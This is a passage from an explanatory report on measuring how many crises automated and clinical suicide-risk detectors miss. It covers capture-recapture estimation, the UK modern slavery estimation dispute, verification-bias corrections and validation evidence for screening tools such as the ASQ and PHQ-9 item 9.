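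The two remaining assumptions are harder to check. Independence means that when one detector finds a crisis, this doesn't change the chance that the other finds it. A banner triggered by a classifier might prompt a user to ask for help through a report form, for example. Equal catchability means that every crisis is as easy to find as every other. Strictly, it is enough for this to be true of one of the detectors. If *s*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ are the chances that A and B find crisis *i*, the expected overlap is:

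*N* × (average *s*ᵢ × average *t*ᵢ + covariance of *s*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ)

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate assumes the covariance is zero. This holds if one detector is equally likely to find every crisis, and the estimate is then sound. If both detectors do better on the same crises, the covariance is positive, the overlap is larger than it would be if they were independent, and the estimated total is too low. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) therefore states the requirement as independence across the population as a whole.

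### When both detectors find the easy cases

Suppose a platform has 1,000 crises. In 600, the user writes explicitly about suicide, and detector A finds 90% of these while detector B finds 80%. In the other 400, the user writes obliquely, and each detector finds 10%. Within each group, the detectors find crises independently of each other.

| | Explicit | Oblique | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crises | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
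| Found by A | 540 | 40 | 580 |
| Found by B | 480 | 40 | 520 |
| Found by both | 432 | 4 | 436 |
| Missed by both | 12 | 324 | 336 |

The platform sees only how many crises the detectors found. It would estimate 580 × 520 / 436, or about 692 crises, and a sensitivity for A of 436 / 520, or 84%. A's true sensitivity is 58%. The platform would conclude that neither detector found 28 of the crises, when the true number is 336.

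The confidence interval, about 679 to 705, does not reflect the error in the estimate. It measures only random variation in which crises each detector found, so more data would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

If reviewers could sort the finds into explicit and oblique, the platform could do the calculation separately for each group. It would get 540 × 480 / 432 = 600 explicit crises and 40 × 40 / 4 = 400 oblique ones, both correct. But the second figure depends on an overlap of only four conversations. By chance, the overlap could have been two, which would give an estimate of 800, or eight, which would give 200. Sorting also helps only if the groups capture what makes a crisis hard to find, and reviewers have seen only the oblique crises that at least one detector could recognize.

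### Why detectors overlap too much or too little

Two language models are likely to be positively dependent because they learn from much of the same text, and developers may tune both on similar examples of crises. Either model can easily detect a phrase such as "I want to kill myself", but both may miss a private code. Using models from two companies might help, but it doesn't make their mistakes independent.

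Literature reviews, in which researchers screen articles for relevance, offer some related evidence. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of screening decisions, some by humans and some by language models, on 316 articles that proved relevant. Seven of the articles appeared in only one set, each time a human one. This hints that humans find articles that models overlook, but the evidence is weak. An article that several similar models found and humans missed would not count as a unique find. The researchers also verified only articles that at least one of four original workflows had put forward, so they could not count the relevant articles that all four missed.

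User reports are a more promising second list because people notice different things than a classifier does. For example, a friend may know that a joke is out of character. But someone who writes openly about suicide is more likely both to trigger a classifier and to alarm a friend, so the two lists are probably still positively dependent. Crises in private chats with a chatbot may have no chance of being reported by anyone else.

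Negative dependence makes the overlap too small, so the detectors look worse than they are. Suppose the same 500 crises are public posts. A finds 300, and the platform removes half of those before other users can see them. Users report 40% of the posts they can see, which is 60 of the posts that A found and 80 of those it missed. The estimated total is 300 × 140 / 60 = 700, and A's sensitivity appears to be 43% instead of 60%.

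Both kinds of dependence can occur in one dataset. HRDAG, a group that estimates deaths in armed conflicts, gives an example in its guide *Multiple Systems Estimation*. Victims who speak to a human rights organization may be unlikely to speak to the state but very likely to speak to a church. The organization's list would then overlap too little with the state's list and too much with the church's.

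When an investigator is confident that any dependence between the detectors is positive, the estimate still gives a lower bound on the number of cases. Böhning and van der Heijden (2015) note that both the Lincoln-Petersen and Chapman estimates are too low when being found once makes a case more likely to be found again. A platform could then say that A's sensitivity is at most 84%, apart from sampling error.

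### Trying different degrees of dependence

A platform can also calculate what its data would imply under different degrees of dependence, using an odds ratio. This is the odds that B finds a crisis A found, divided by the odds that B finds one A missed. If the odds ratio is *r*, then:

crises missed by both = *r* × (*a* − *m*)(*b* − *m*) / *m*

When *r* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary estimate. The next table applies it to the first example, in which the detectors find 300 and 200 cases, with 120 found by both.

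| Odds ratio | Missed by both | Total crises | Sensitivity of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 440 | 68% |
| 1 | 120 | 500 | 60% |
| 2 | 240 | 620 | 48% |
| 5 | 600 | 980 | 31% |
| 12 | 1,440 | 1,820 | 16% |

The observed counts fit every row equally well, so an analyst has to use outside knowledge to choose a plausible range of odds ratios. In the example of explicit and oblique crises, the true odds ratio is 12, which may look extreme. An analyst who had considered only values up to 3 would have reported a range that excluded the truth.

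### Adding a third list

Three detectors produce seven observable combinations (A only, A and B but not C, and so on) and one unseen group, the crises that all three missed. Investigators can use the seven counts to estimate some of the dependence between the detectors instead of assuming there is none. This approach is also called multiple systems estimation.

The usual tool is a log-linear model, which treats the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of terms. There is one term for each list, a "two-way interaction" for each pair of lists that overlap more or less than independence predicts, and possibly a "three-way interaction." Seven counts are not enough to estimate all of these and the unseen group too, so analysts normally assume that there is no three-way interaction. This means that the odds ratio between A and B is the same among crises that C found as among those it missed.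 Write *n* with three digits for each count, so that *n*₁₁₀ is the number that A and B found and C missed. Setting the two odds ratios equal gives:

*n*₀₀₀ = (*n*₁₁₁ × *n*₁₀₀ × *n*₀₁₀ × *n*₀₀₁) / (*n*₁₁₀ × *n*₁₀₁ × *n*₀₁₁)

Suppose we add a detector C that finds 70% of the 600 explicit crises and 10% of the 400 oblique ones. On average, the three detectors together would find 705 crises and miss 295. The formula estimates 95 missed, for a total of 800 and a sensitivity for A of 72%. This is better than the two-detector estimates of 692 and 84%, but still far from the true values of 1,000 and 58%. The model also fits the seven counts perfectly, so we could not detect the error from the data.

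Binette and Steorts (2021) explain in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* that every such method needs a rule connecting the pattern of observed finds to the chance that every list misses a case, and that the observed data contain no information about whether the rule is right. This also applies to latent class models, which divide cases into hidden groups, such as easy and hard ones.

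Investigators can partly check the method by treating the crises on one list as a population of known size. C found 460 crises. Of these, A found 382, B found 340, and both found about 303, so the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 429, or 7% too low. This shortfall is a correct sign of positive dependence, but it greatly understates the error for all crises, where the estimate from A and B is 31% too low. The crises that C found are mostly explicit, so the check hardly tests the difficult ones.

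Simulations with realistic kinds of dependence between detectors have given mixed results. Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016), in *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, simulated populations of 5,000 disease cases and three surveillance systems. In some scenarios the systems referred cases to each other, or older patients were easier to find. Each of the five methods they tested was biased in at least one scenario. In the most complicated scenario, methods that allowed earlier detection to change the chance of later detection came within 20% to 30% of the true total. Wesson (2022), in *Evaluating tools for capture recapture model selection*, warns that choosing the wrong log-linear model can produce implausible totals.

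### The dispute over modern slavery in the UK

Statisticians have argued about these assumptions for nearly two centuries. Binette and Steorts write that Adolphe Quetelet wanted to use the method for censuses but gave it up after a critic questioned its foundations. The most instructive recent argument is about counting victims of modern slavery, who are hard to find, like people in crisis.

In 2014 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published an estimate that the country had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013. Bernard Silverman produced it from six lists, which came from local authorities, charities and other non-governmental organizations, police forces, other government bodies, the National Crime Agency and the general public. The lists contained 2,744 different people, and 91% of them appeared on only one list. If the central estimate of about 11,400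 was right, the lists included about 24% of the victims.

*Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery* (2020) describes how Silverman began with a log-linear model that treated the lists as independent, then added two-way interactions one at a time. At each step he chose the interaction that most improved a standard score of model quality, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra terms. He stopped when the next interaction did not improve the score or was not statistically significant. He included no three-way interactions.

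Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, made two main objections. The first was that the published interval ignored the uncertainty in choosing the model. On the five-list version of the data they used, Silverman's method gave an estimate of 11,313 victims, with an interval of 9,889 to 13,063. When they included all ten two-way interactions instead of selecting among them, the estimate barely changed, to 11,233, but the interval widened to 6,155 to 20,761. They also simulated 10,000 datasets in which they knew the number of unseen victims. The 95% intervals from Silverman's method contained the true number only 39% of the time, compared with 94% for the model with all ten interactions.

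The second objection was that nobody had justified leaving out three-way interactions. Whitehead and colleagues started with all the two-way and three-way interactions and removed those that contributed least. The final model kept two three-way interactions and estimated 5,552 victims, with an interval of 4,407 to 7,485. That estimate is about half the official figure, and its interval does not overlap the official one. When they kept every two-way and three-way interaction, and replaced some zero counts with small numbers to make the calculation possible, the interval ran from 2,751 to 64,373. They concluded that the method was unsuitable for this purpose and suggested tracking the number of known victims instead.

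Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) defended the method in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*. According to the rejoinder, they described it as widely accepted, argued that richer countries had no reliable way to count victims before it, and said that the critics' reasoning would "disqualify the entire field of statistical modelling." They also argued that the simulation should have started from a model without the four two-way interactions that the original analysis had found non-significant, which would have tested the method on data that suited it.

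Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues replied in *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (2020) that a sound method should work whichever model is true. They pointed out that a simulation by Chan, Silverman and Vincent, in *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (2020), had also found poor coverage, with unadjusted 95% intervals containing the truth 61% of the time. Chan and colleagues had developed a correction based on bootstrapping, which repeats the whole analysis on resampled data. It raised coverage to 90% in one example and widened the UK interval to between 9,300 and 14,300. Whitehead and colleagues called this promising but noted that it did not address three-way interactions. They had never seen an intuitive explanation of what it means to assume there are none, and it is hard to imagine how an official could judge whether that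 assumption holds for police and charity records.

The critics were right about the first objection, and the method's developers have largely accepted it. Silverman, Chan and Vincent (2023) write in *Bootstrapping Multiple Systems Estimates to Account for Model Selection* that intervals that take the selected model for granted make estimates look more accurate than they are. Silverman had already found in a 2020 paper that the results could be unstable. In data from the Netherlands, merging the two smallest lists raised the estimate from about 60,000 victims to 146,000. For the UK, his new Bayesian method, which still left out three-way interactions, gave an estimate of about 12,300.

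The second objection doesn't prove that the official estimate was too high. The critics' model did better than Silverman's by one common score and worse by another. But the dispute is over a factor of two, and no analysis of the same lists can settle it.

Officials still disagree about the method. Whitehead and colleagues quote the UK's Office for National Statistics as recommending in March 2020 against repeating it, because of problems with both the data sources and the statistical model. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025) called it the most cost-efficient and least biased option. Researchers at the University of Nottingham's Rights Lab, where Silverman, Chan and Vincent developed their methods, wrote that report. In response to the statistics office, they propose better access to lists, which would not resolve the objection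 to the model. For now, nobody can repeat the estimate with the national referral records, because the Home Office merges multiple referrals of the same person into one, which deletes the overlap.

### Making one list random

Unlike the Home Office, a platform stores the conversations it wants to search, so it can draw a random sample of them and use the crises in that sample as the second list. An oblique crisis is then just as likely to be on that list as an explicit one, so the covariance is zero however much the detector's hit rate varies between crises.

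Lyles and colleagues developed this "anchor stream" design in 2022. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, applied an extended version to breast cancer. Hospitals in the Atlanta area had reported patients whose cancer had apparently returned, and the researchers added a random sample of 200 patients whose medical records they had specialists check. If the reports are accurate, the estimate is:

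total cases = cases already found + (cases found only in the random sample / sampling rate)

This is the same estimate that a platform gets from a random audit of unflagged conversations. It is more precise than the Lincoln-Petersen estimate from the same sample, which in effect uses the overlap to estimate a sampling rate that the platform already knows exactly. If the existing detectors have a combined sensitivity of *s*, the variance is about *s* times that of the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, so the gain is largest for poor detectors.

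Suppose the 1,000 crises on the earlier platform are scattered among a million conversations. A and B together found 664 and missed the other 336. A random 5% of all the conversations would contain about 17 of the missed crises, so the estimated total is 664 + 17 / 0.05 = 1,004, with a standard error of about 80. A's estimated sensitivity is then 580 / 1,004, or 58%, which is correct. However, reviewers have to read close to 50,000 conversations to get this estimate.

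A smaller sample can still show that a capture-recapture estimate is badly wrong. The overlap of A and B implied that they had both missed only 28 crises. If that were true, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would have less than a 1% chance of containing three or more of those crises. With 336 missed crises, the chance is about 65%. A platform could spend a few months reading such a sample and discover that its two detectors are far from independent, though it would still not know the miss rate precisely.

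Ge and colleagues show that a platform using this design can merge all its detectors' lists into one before comparing it with the random sample, so it doesn't matter how the detectors depend on each other. Reviewers also don't have to confirm every flag, because they can estimate precision from the flagged conversations in the random sample, although there may be few of these when crises are rare. The Ash audit was close to this design, with the conversations flagged by its language-model judge as one list and the clinicians' random sample as the other.

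The random sample must stay independent in practice as well as by design. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance*, use the example of voluntary COVID-19 testing on a university campus. They recommend choosing the random sample after the voluntary testing period, because students who knew they had been selected might change their minds about volunteering. A platform should likewise draw its sample after the detectors have run and users have had time to send reports. It should also hide earlier flags from the reviewers, because the flags may influence their labels and bring back the dependence that random sampling removed.

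## How clinical studies validate a screening test

Medical researchers who test a screening questionnaire have an advantage over a platform auditing its detector, because they can interview the patients it did not flag instead of only reading what they wrote. In this section, the detector is usually a questionnaire and a case is always a person.

### The standard design

In the standard design, researchers enroll every eligible patient who arrives during a set period (a consecutive series), so that staff can't favor clear-cut cases. Each patient gets both the screening test and the reference standard, such as a psychiatrist's interview. The interviewer doesn't know the test result, and whoever scores the test doesn't know what the interviewer concluded.

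In *Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ)*, Horowitz, Bridge and colleagues (2012) followed part of this plan to develop a screening test for young people in emergency departments. They asked 524 patients aged 10 to 21 at three US hospitals 17 candidate questions, then gave them a longer questionnaire, the Suicidal Ideation Questionnaire, as the reference standard. It classed 98 patients as at elevated risk. The researchers kept four questions, which ask whether the patient has wished to be dead, felt that they or their family would be better off if they were dead, recently thought about killing themselves, or ever attempted suicide. A "yes" to any of them counts as a positive screen. The four questions flagged 95 of the 98 patients, a sensitivity of 96.9% (95% interval 91.3% to 99.4%).

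Several features of the study probably make the test look more accurate than it is. The researchers enrolled a convenience sample instead of a consecutive series. They used the same patients to choose the four questions and to measure the test's sensitivity, and did not confirm the result in a second group. A teenager who hid suicidal thoughts on one questionnaire could also hide them on the other, and would then count as a correct negative. Of the 803 eligible patients, 274 declined to take part, including 18 in acute psychiatric distress and 22 who objected to the questions.

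The mix of patients matters even more. People with psychiatric complaints made up less than 5% of visits to these departments but a third of the sample, and they accounted for 84 of the 98 cases. The 344 patients who came for a medical reason, such as an ankle injury, included only 14 cases. The ASQ found 13 of them, a sensitivity of 92.9% with an interval from 66.1% to 99.8%. In an ordinary department where 5% of patients came for psychiatric reasons, the study's rates imply that about six in ten at-risk patients would have come for medical reasons. The narrow overall interval therefore mainly describes patients whom staff already had reason to ask about suicide.

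### Interviewing only some of the negatives

Because interviewing everyone is expensive, many researchers use a two-phase design. First, everyone takes the test. Then researchers interview all or most of the people who tested positive but only a sample of those who tested negative.

Suppose 10,000 patients take a questionnaire and 500 of them are suicidal. The questionnaire flags 450 of the 500 and 950 of the other 9,500. Clinicians interview all 1,400 patients who tested positive and a random tenth of the 8,600 who tested negative, which takes 2,260 interviews instead of 10,000. They would expect to find 5 suicidal patients among the 860 negatives they interview, each representing ten. The estimated sensitivity is 450 / (450 + 50), or 90%, with an interval of roughly 79% to 97%. Interviewing everyone would have narrowed the interval to between 87% and 92%.

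If the researchers ignored the sampling and divided 450 by 455, verification bias would raise the estimate to 99%. The standard correction, which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983, also works when researchers verify only some of the positives. Let *n*₁ be the number of people who tested positive, *v*₁ the number of those whom researchers verified and *d*₁ the number of real cases among the verified. Let *n*₀, *v*₀ and *d*₀ be the same counts for people who tested negative. Then:

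corrected sensitivity = (*n*₁*d*₁/*v*₁) / (*n*₁*d*₁/*v*₁ + *n*₀*d*₀/*v*₀)

If researchers verify every positive, this becomes the formula for a random audit of unflagged cases.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) uses an invented cancer screening study of 500 people. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Using only the people who had biopsies, sensitivity is 50 / 55, or 91%. The correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied people to everyone with the same scan result. This gives an estimated 67 cancers among the people with abnormal scans and 50 among the rest, so sensitivity falls to 67 / 117, or 57%, while specificity rises from 58% to 91%. Without the correction, doctors would conclude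 that the scan misses few cancers and raises many false alarms, when it actually misses many cancers and raises few false alarms.

The Begg-Greenes method assumes that, among people with the same test result, those who have the disease are as likely to be verified as those who don't. Random selection guarantees this, but in many studies doctors and patients decide who gets the reference standard. Suppose that, among people with normal scans in the cancer example, those with cancer were twice as likely to have a biopsy, perhaps because their doctors noticed other symptoms. The correct estimate would be 71% instead of 57%. If those with cancer were half as likely to have a biopsy, the correct estimate would be 43%. In suicide screening the error could easily go in either direction, since a worried nurse may arrange an interview for someone who screened negative, while a patient who is hiding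 a plan may refuse one.

*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) analyzes data from 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Doctors ordered an angiogram, an invasive test that served as the reference standard, for 30% of the patients with abnormal scans but only 3.5% of those with normal ones.

| Method | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
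| Verified patients only | 97.5% | 95% to 100% |
| Begg-Greenes correction | 81.9% | 68% to 93% |
| A model in which verification may also depend on the disease | 71.2% | 62% to 80% |

The third method isn't necessarily the most accurate, because it has to make its own assumptions about patients whose disease status nobody knows. Without any assumptions, sensitivity could be anywhere from 14% to 99.6%. It would be 14% if every unverified patient with a normal scan had heart disease and no unverified patient with an abnormal scan did, and 99.6% if the reverse were true.

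### Corrections that depend on a handful of patients

Even when the assumption holds, the Begg-Greenes correction is unreliable if researchers have verified few false negatives (cases the test missed). Cronin and Vickers varied the number of cancers among the 40 people in their example who had normal scans and were biopsied.

| Cancers found among the 40 | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
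| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

In a study of 500 people, changing one patient's diagnosis can move the estimated sensitivity by 13 percentage points. A real study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer had this problem. Of its 435 women, 122 had the reference examination. None of those 122 was a false negative, so the study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. With one false negative, the figure would have been 70%.

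Cronin and Vickers then simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher on the test than a randomly chosen person without it, and set the true AUC to 0.75. In each simulated study, they hid the disease status of most participants, more often for people with low scores, and then applied the correction. In five studies with 10% of people verified, the corrected AUC ranged from 0.55, barely better than guessing, to 0.85, which most doctors would consider good.

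They repeated this 2,000 times for each of several patterns of verification and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true value.

| Share of people verified | Pattern of verification | Intervals containing the true AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Typical of screening studies | 77% |
| 30% | Typical of screening studies | 89% |
| 60% | Typical of screening studies | 93% |
| 10% | Arranged to include more false negatives | 93% |
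| 60% | Arranged to include almost none | 67% |

The last two rows show that the number of false negatives matters more than the share of people verified. A study that verified 60% of its participants did worse than one that verified 10%, because it almost never checked the people with the lowest scores. Bootstrapping doesn't solve the problem, because if the data contain no false negatives, no resample will contain any either.

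The correction can be stable even when researchers verify few of the negatives. In a study of heart scans in 14,273 people, only 97 of the 6,745 with normal scans had an angiogram, and 32 of those 97 had heart disease. The corrected sensitivity was 65%, with a published interval of 63% to 68%. Cronin and Vickers estimate that it would have been 68% with 25 false negatives instead of 32, and 62% with 40. Chance alone could easily produce either count, so the published interval is probably too narrow, as they also suspect. Even a stable estimate can be wrong. If doctors chose the 97 patients because they looked ill, the true sensitivity could be well above 65%.

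Checking a small sample of the cases a test cleared is less useful in crisis detection than in cardiology, because misses are much rarer. Checking 97 people with normal heart scans turned up 32 misses, but checking 97 unflagged conversations in the running example would almost certainly turn up none.

### Severe cases and mild ones

A detector usually finds severe, obvious cases more easily than mild ones, so its measured sensitivity depends on the mix of severe and mild cases. This is called spectrum bias. Suppose a questionnaire flags 95% of people with a suicide plan and 50% of people with passing thoughts of suicide. In a psychiatric clinic where 80% of the cases have a plan, its sensitivity is 86%. In a general practice where 20% of the cases do, it is 59%. Both figures are correct, but a practice that relied on the clinic's figure would miss about two in five cases instead of the one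 in seven it expected.

The mix of people who are not cases also affects the results. In the original ASQ study, specificity was 93.9% among medical patients but only 65.6% among psychiatric patients. Psychiatric patients could screen positive because of an old suicide attempt, even if they were not at elevated risk that day.

*Assessment of Selective and Universal Screening for Suicide Risk* (DeVylder, Ryan and colleagues, 2019) gives some evidence of how broader screening affects sensitivity. From 2013 to 2016, nurses at one Baltimore hospital gave the ASQ mainly to young people who came to the emergency department with psychiatric or behavioral problems. From 2017, they gave it to nearly everyone aged 10 to 18. The researchers then checked who returned within three months because of suicidal thoughts or behavior, or died by suicide. Selective screening had flagged 84.6% of those people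 (about 77 of 91), and universal screening 60.0% (27 of 45). The drop is plausibly due to universal screening including patients with less obvious problems. But the two periods also differed in other ways, and some medical patients may have become suicidal only after their visit.

The gap is even larger for a widely used autism questionnaire for toddlers. *Autism screening and diagnosis in children with congenital heart disease* (Kamal, 2026) lists a sensitivity of 83% to 85% in the questionnaire's original validation sample and 38.8% in a large group of ordinary primary care patients. Both groups came from the general population, so spectrum bias may not be the main cause. Differences in how the researchers looked for children the questionnaire had missed could explain the gap. Kamal suspects verification bias in a third study, of children with heart disease, because clinicians and families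 decided who got a full evaluation. Six of the children screened in that study had autism, and the interval for its sensitivity ran from 33% to 100%.

Researchers can limit spectrum bias by reporting sensitivity separately for each level of severity. Anyone who knows the mix of severity in their own clinic can then weight the figures to match, provided the study included enough cases at each level.

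### The evidence for three suicide screening tests

The most widely used tests include the ASQ, the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and item 9 of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. People answering item 9 report how often in the past two weeks they have had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. The table shows results for the ASQ and item 9.

| Test and study | Reference standard | People | Cases | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity |
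|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ, Horowitz and colleagues | Longer questionnaire, same visit | 524 | 98 | 96.9% (91.3% to 99.4%) | 87.6% |
| ASQ, same study, medical patients | Longer questionnaire, same visit | 344 | 14 | 92.9% (66.1% to 99.8%) | 93.9% |
| ASQ, DeVylder and colleagues, selective | Return visit or suicide within 3 months | 4,666 | 91 | 84.6% (75.5% to 91.3%) | 70.3% |
| ASQ, DeVylder and colleagues, universal | Return visit or suicide within 3 months | 9,080 | 45 | 60.0% (44.2% to 74.3%) | 92.7% |
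| Item 9, Simon and colleagues (2013) | Later suicide attempt in records | 84,418 | 709 | 78% (74% to 81%) | 70% |
| Item 9, same study | Later suicide in records | 84,418 | 46 | 80% (66% to 91%) | 70% |

The item 9 percentages come from Runeson, Odeberg and colleagues (2017), in *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk*. Their summary lists 46 events for both attempts and suicides, but 46 is the number of suicides. An interval as narrow as 74% to 81% fits the 709 attempts rather than 46 events.

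These figures for item 9 depend on a low threshold, at which about 30% of patients screen positive. SPRC's *PHQ-9 and Suicide Prevention* gives results from the same study for a higher threshold. The 13% of patients who had such thoughts on more than half the days accounted for 53% of the attempts and 54% of the suicides over the following year, so the higher threshold missed nearly half of each. Teenagers seem harder to screen this way. In *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, 67.9% of the adolescents who attempted suicide within a year had reported no such thoughts on item 9, which implies a sensitivity of 32%.

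The ASQ is now common in adult care too. *Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting* describes a US medical center that gave it 76,924 times in a year, mostly to adults, and cites a 2020 validation study in which its sensitivity for adult medical patients was 100%. The uncertainty in that figure depends on the number of cases. If a test finds every case, the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity starts at 69% with 10 cases and at 93% with 50.

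In 2011, Kelly Posner and colleagues published the first major study of the Columbia scale, using data from 124 adolescents in a treatment study for suicide attempters, 312 depressed adolescents in a drug trial and 237 adults in psychiatric emergency care. NIMH's *Widely Used Screening Tool Shown to Successfully Predict Suicide Attempts* reported that the scale could help identify people at risk of a later attempt, but cautioned that the samples were not widely representative. Clinicians already knew that most of these people were unwell, so spectrum bias is a particular concern if a school or a chatbot company wants to use the scale on everyone.

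Runeson and colleagues set a minimum standard for tests of this kind, requiring a sensitivity above 80% and a specificity above 50% for later suicides or attempts. They found 35 relevant studies among 7,939 abstracts and excluded 14 for a high risk of bias. The remaining studies covered 15 instruments, none of which met the standard. They accepted only one study of the Columbia scale, and its 124 patients were too few for them to assess the scale.

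Some tests failed because they flagged most people. The Manchester Self-Harm Rule caught 97% of later attempts, but its specificity was 20%, so it also flagged four out of five people who made no attempt. By contrast, the SAD PERSONS scale had a specificity of 97% but caught only 15% of later attempts. Runeson and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are arbitrary and lenient. A detector that just met their 50% benchmark for specificity would be useless on a platform, because it would raise about 500,000 false alarms in every million conversations.

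### Suicidal today or suicidal later

The original ASQ study tested whether the questions identify people who are suicidal on the day they answer, while the studies that Runeson and colleagues reviewed tested whether an instrument predicts later suicide attempts or suicides.

In *Prediction of Suicide Attempts and Suicide-Related Events Among Adolescents* (2023), Brent, Horowitz and colleagues tested whether the ASQ predicts suicide attempts. They screened adolescents in 15 US emergency departments. Three months later, interviewers who did not know the screening results reached 2,740 of the adolescents or their parents by telephone. By then 163 of the adolescents had attempted suicide. The ASQ had flagged 155 of them, a sensitivity of 95.1% (interval 91.8% to 98.4%), but its specificity was only 58.8%.

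That specificity would be a misleading measure of how well the ASQ detects a current crisis. Among the adolescents who made no attempt, 704 had said during screening that they had thought about killing themselves in the past week. Their positive screens were false alarms as predictions of an attempt, but they correctly detected current suicidal thoughts. A chatbot company that wants to offer help to people who are suicidal now should count those 704 as successes.

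The Baltimore data also provide a rough check on how well the screen detects patients who are currently suicidal. Of the 1,162 young people who had come to the hospital because of suicidal thoughts or behavior, 150 (13%) screened negative. DeVylder and colleagues report 14.8% because they divide by the 1,012 who screened positive. They suggest that some of these patients no longer had suicidal thoughts by the time a nurse asked, and that others chose not to talk about them. Parents were sometimes in the room. In the original study, researchers interviewed patients without their parents, and the questions missed only 3%.

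The ASQ flagged 95% of later attempts in Brent and colleagues' study but 60% of later hospital visits and deaths in DeVylder and colleagues' study, a gap that is harder to explain. The difference in patients is a likelier explanation than the difference in outcomes, because when Brent and colleagues looked at visits to a hospital or emergency department for suicidal thoughts or attempts, sensitivity was still 92%. By design, 40% of their sample had come with psychiatric symptoms, and these patients accounted for 149 of the 163 attempts. The adolescents in their study also answered on a tablet, which may have made it easier to be honest. Patients with only physical symptoms, the group that universal screening adds, made just 14 of the attempts.

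### Waiting to see who was missed

When nobody can verify the negatives at the time of the test, follow-up can supply the ground truth. Cancer screening programs count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled test. The programs estimate sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers that screening found by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. Some interval cancers were visible on the original scan but overlooked, while others grew afterward.

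Suicide researchers can do something similar with medical records, which cover far more people than a research team could interview. *Risk of Suicide Attempt and Suicide Death* (Simon, Coleman and colleagues, 2016) linked 1,228,308 depression questionnaires from 509,945 outpatients to suicide attempts and deaths over the next two years.

Follow-up can also reveal misses that selective checking overlooked. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide Risk Screening*, studied 8,819 students at two universities in Beijing. The counseling centers invited about 20% of them for an assessment. Counselors saw 506 and classed 52 as suicide risks. The new screening method had flagged all 52, a sensitivity of 100%. Over the next six months, counselors assessed 320 students who sought help and classed another 37 as suicide risks. Including them lowered sensitivity to 88.8%, which means the method had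 missed ten of the 89. All ten must have been among the later 37, so sensitivity in that group was only 73%. Some of those students may have become suicidal after the screening, but the calculation also omits suicidal students who received neither an invitation nor any later help.

A test's measured sensitivity depends on how long researchers follow people afterward. Suppose 20 people attempt suicide in the month after a test. All of them were already suicidal when they took it, and the test flagged 16, so its sensitivity is 80%. During the rest of the year, another 60 people become suicidal and make an attempt, and the test had flagged 18 of them for other reasons, such as a past attempt. Sensitivity over the whole year is 34 / 80, or 43%, although the test is no worse at recognizing people who are currently suicidal. In the study of adolescents and item 9, sensitivity likewise fell as the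 follow-up period grew longer. If the period is very short, however, few people will have made an attempt, and the confidence interval will be wide.

Treatment can also distort the estimate. Suppose those 16 flagged people get help that prevents half of their attempts, while the 4 whom the test missed get none. Researchers would see 8 attempts among flagged people and 4 among the others, and would calculate a sensitivity of 67% instead of 80%. If the help prevented all 16 attempts, measured sensitivity would be zero. This could have affected the item 9 results, since clinicians saw the patients' answers, and Psychiatric News (2013) quotes the researchers as saying that the risks they found "reflect the consequences of any clinical response." At the Baltimore hospital, doctors also evaluated patients who screened positive and referred some of them for treatment. That could instead have raised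 measured sensitivity, because patients whom staff tell to come back if the thoughts return may be more likely to make the kind of visit that counts as a success for the test.

Researchers also lose track of some participants. Brent and colleagues reached only 70% of the adolescents they had screened, and those they lost were more likely to be Black, to come from poorer families and to have psychiatric symptoms. If the 1,193 missing adolescents attempted suicide at the same rate as the rest, there would be about 71 more attempts. If the ASQ had flagged only 80% of those, its overall sensitivity would be 91% instead of 95%.

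Hospital records miss attempts too. DeVylder and colleagues could not see visits to other hospitals or deaths outside the state. Of the 163 adolescents in Brent and colleagues' study who attempted suicide, 68 (42%) had no suicide-related visit to any hospital or emergency department, according to the interviews. A study that relied on hospital records would have counted those 68 as not having attempted suicide.

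Another problem, called differential verification, arises when researchers use follow-up for some people and a better reference standard for others. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had an angiogram, and the researchers counted the other 74 as free of clots because they showed no sign of one during follow-up. If a clot dissolved without causing symptoms, the scan that missed it would count as a correct negative. Similarly, a platform that interviewed flagged users but only waited to see what happened to the others would probably overestimate its detector's sensitivity.

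### What carries over to automated detectors

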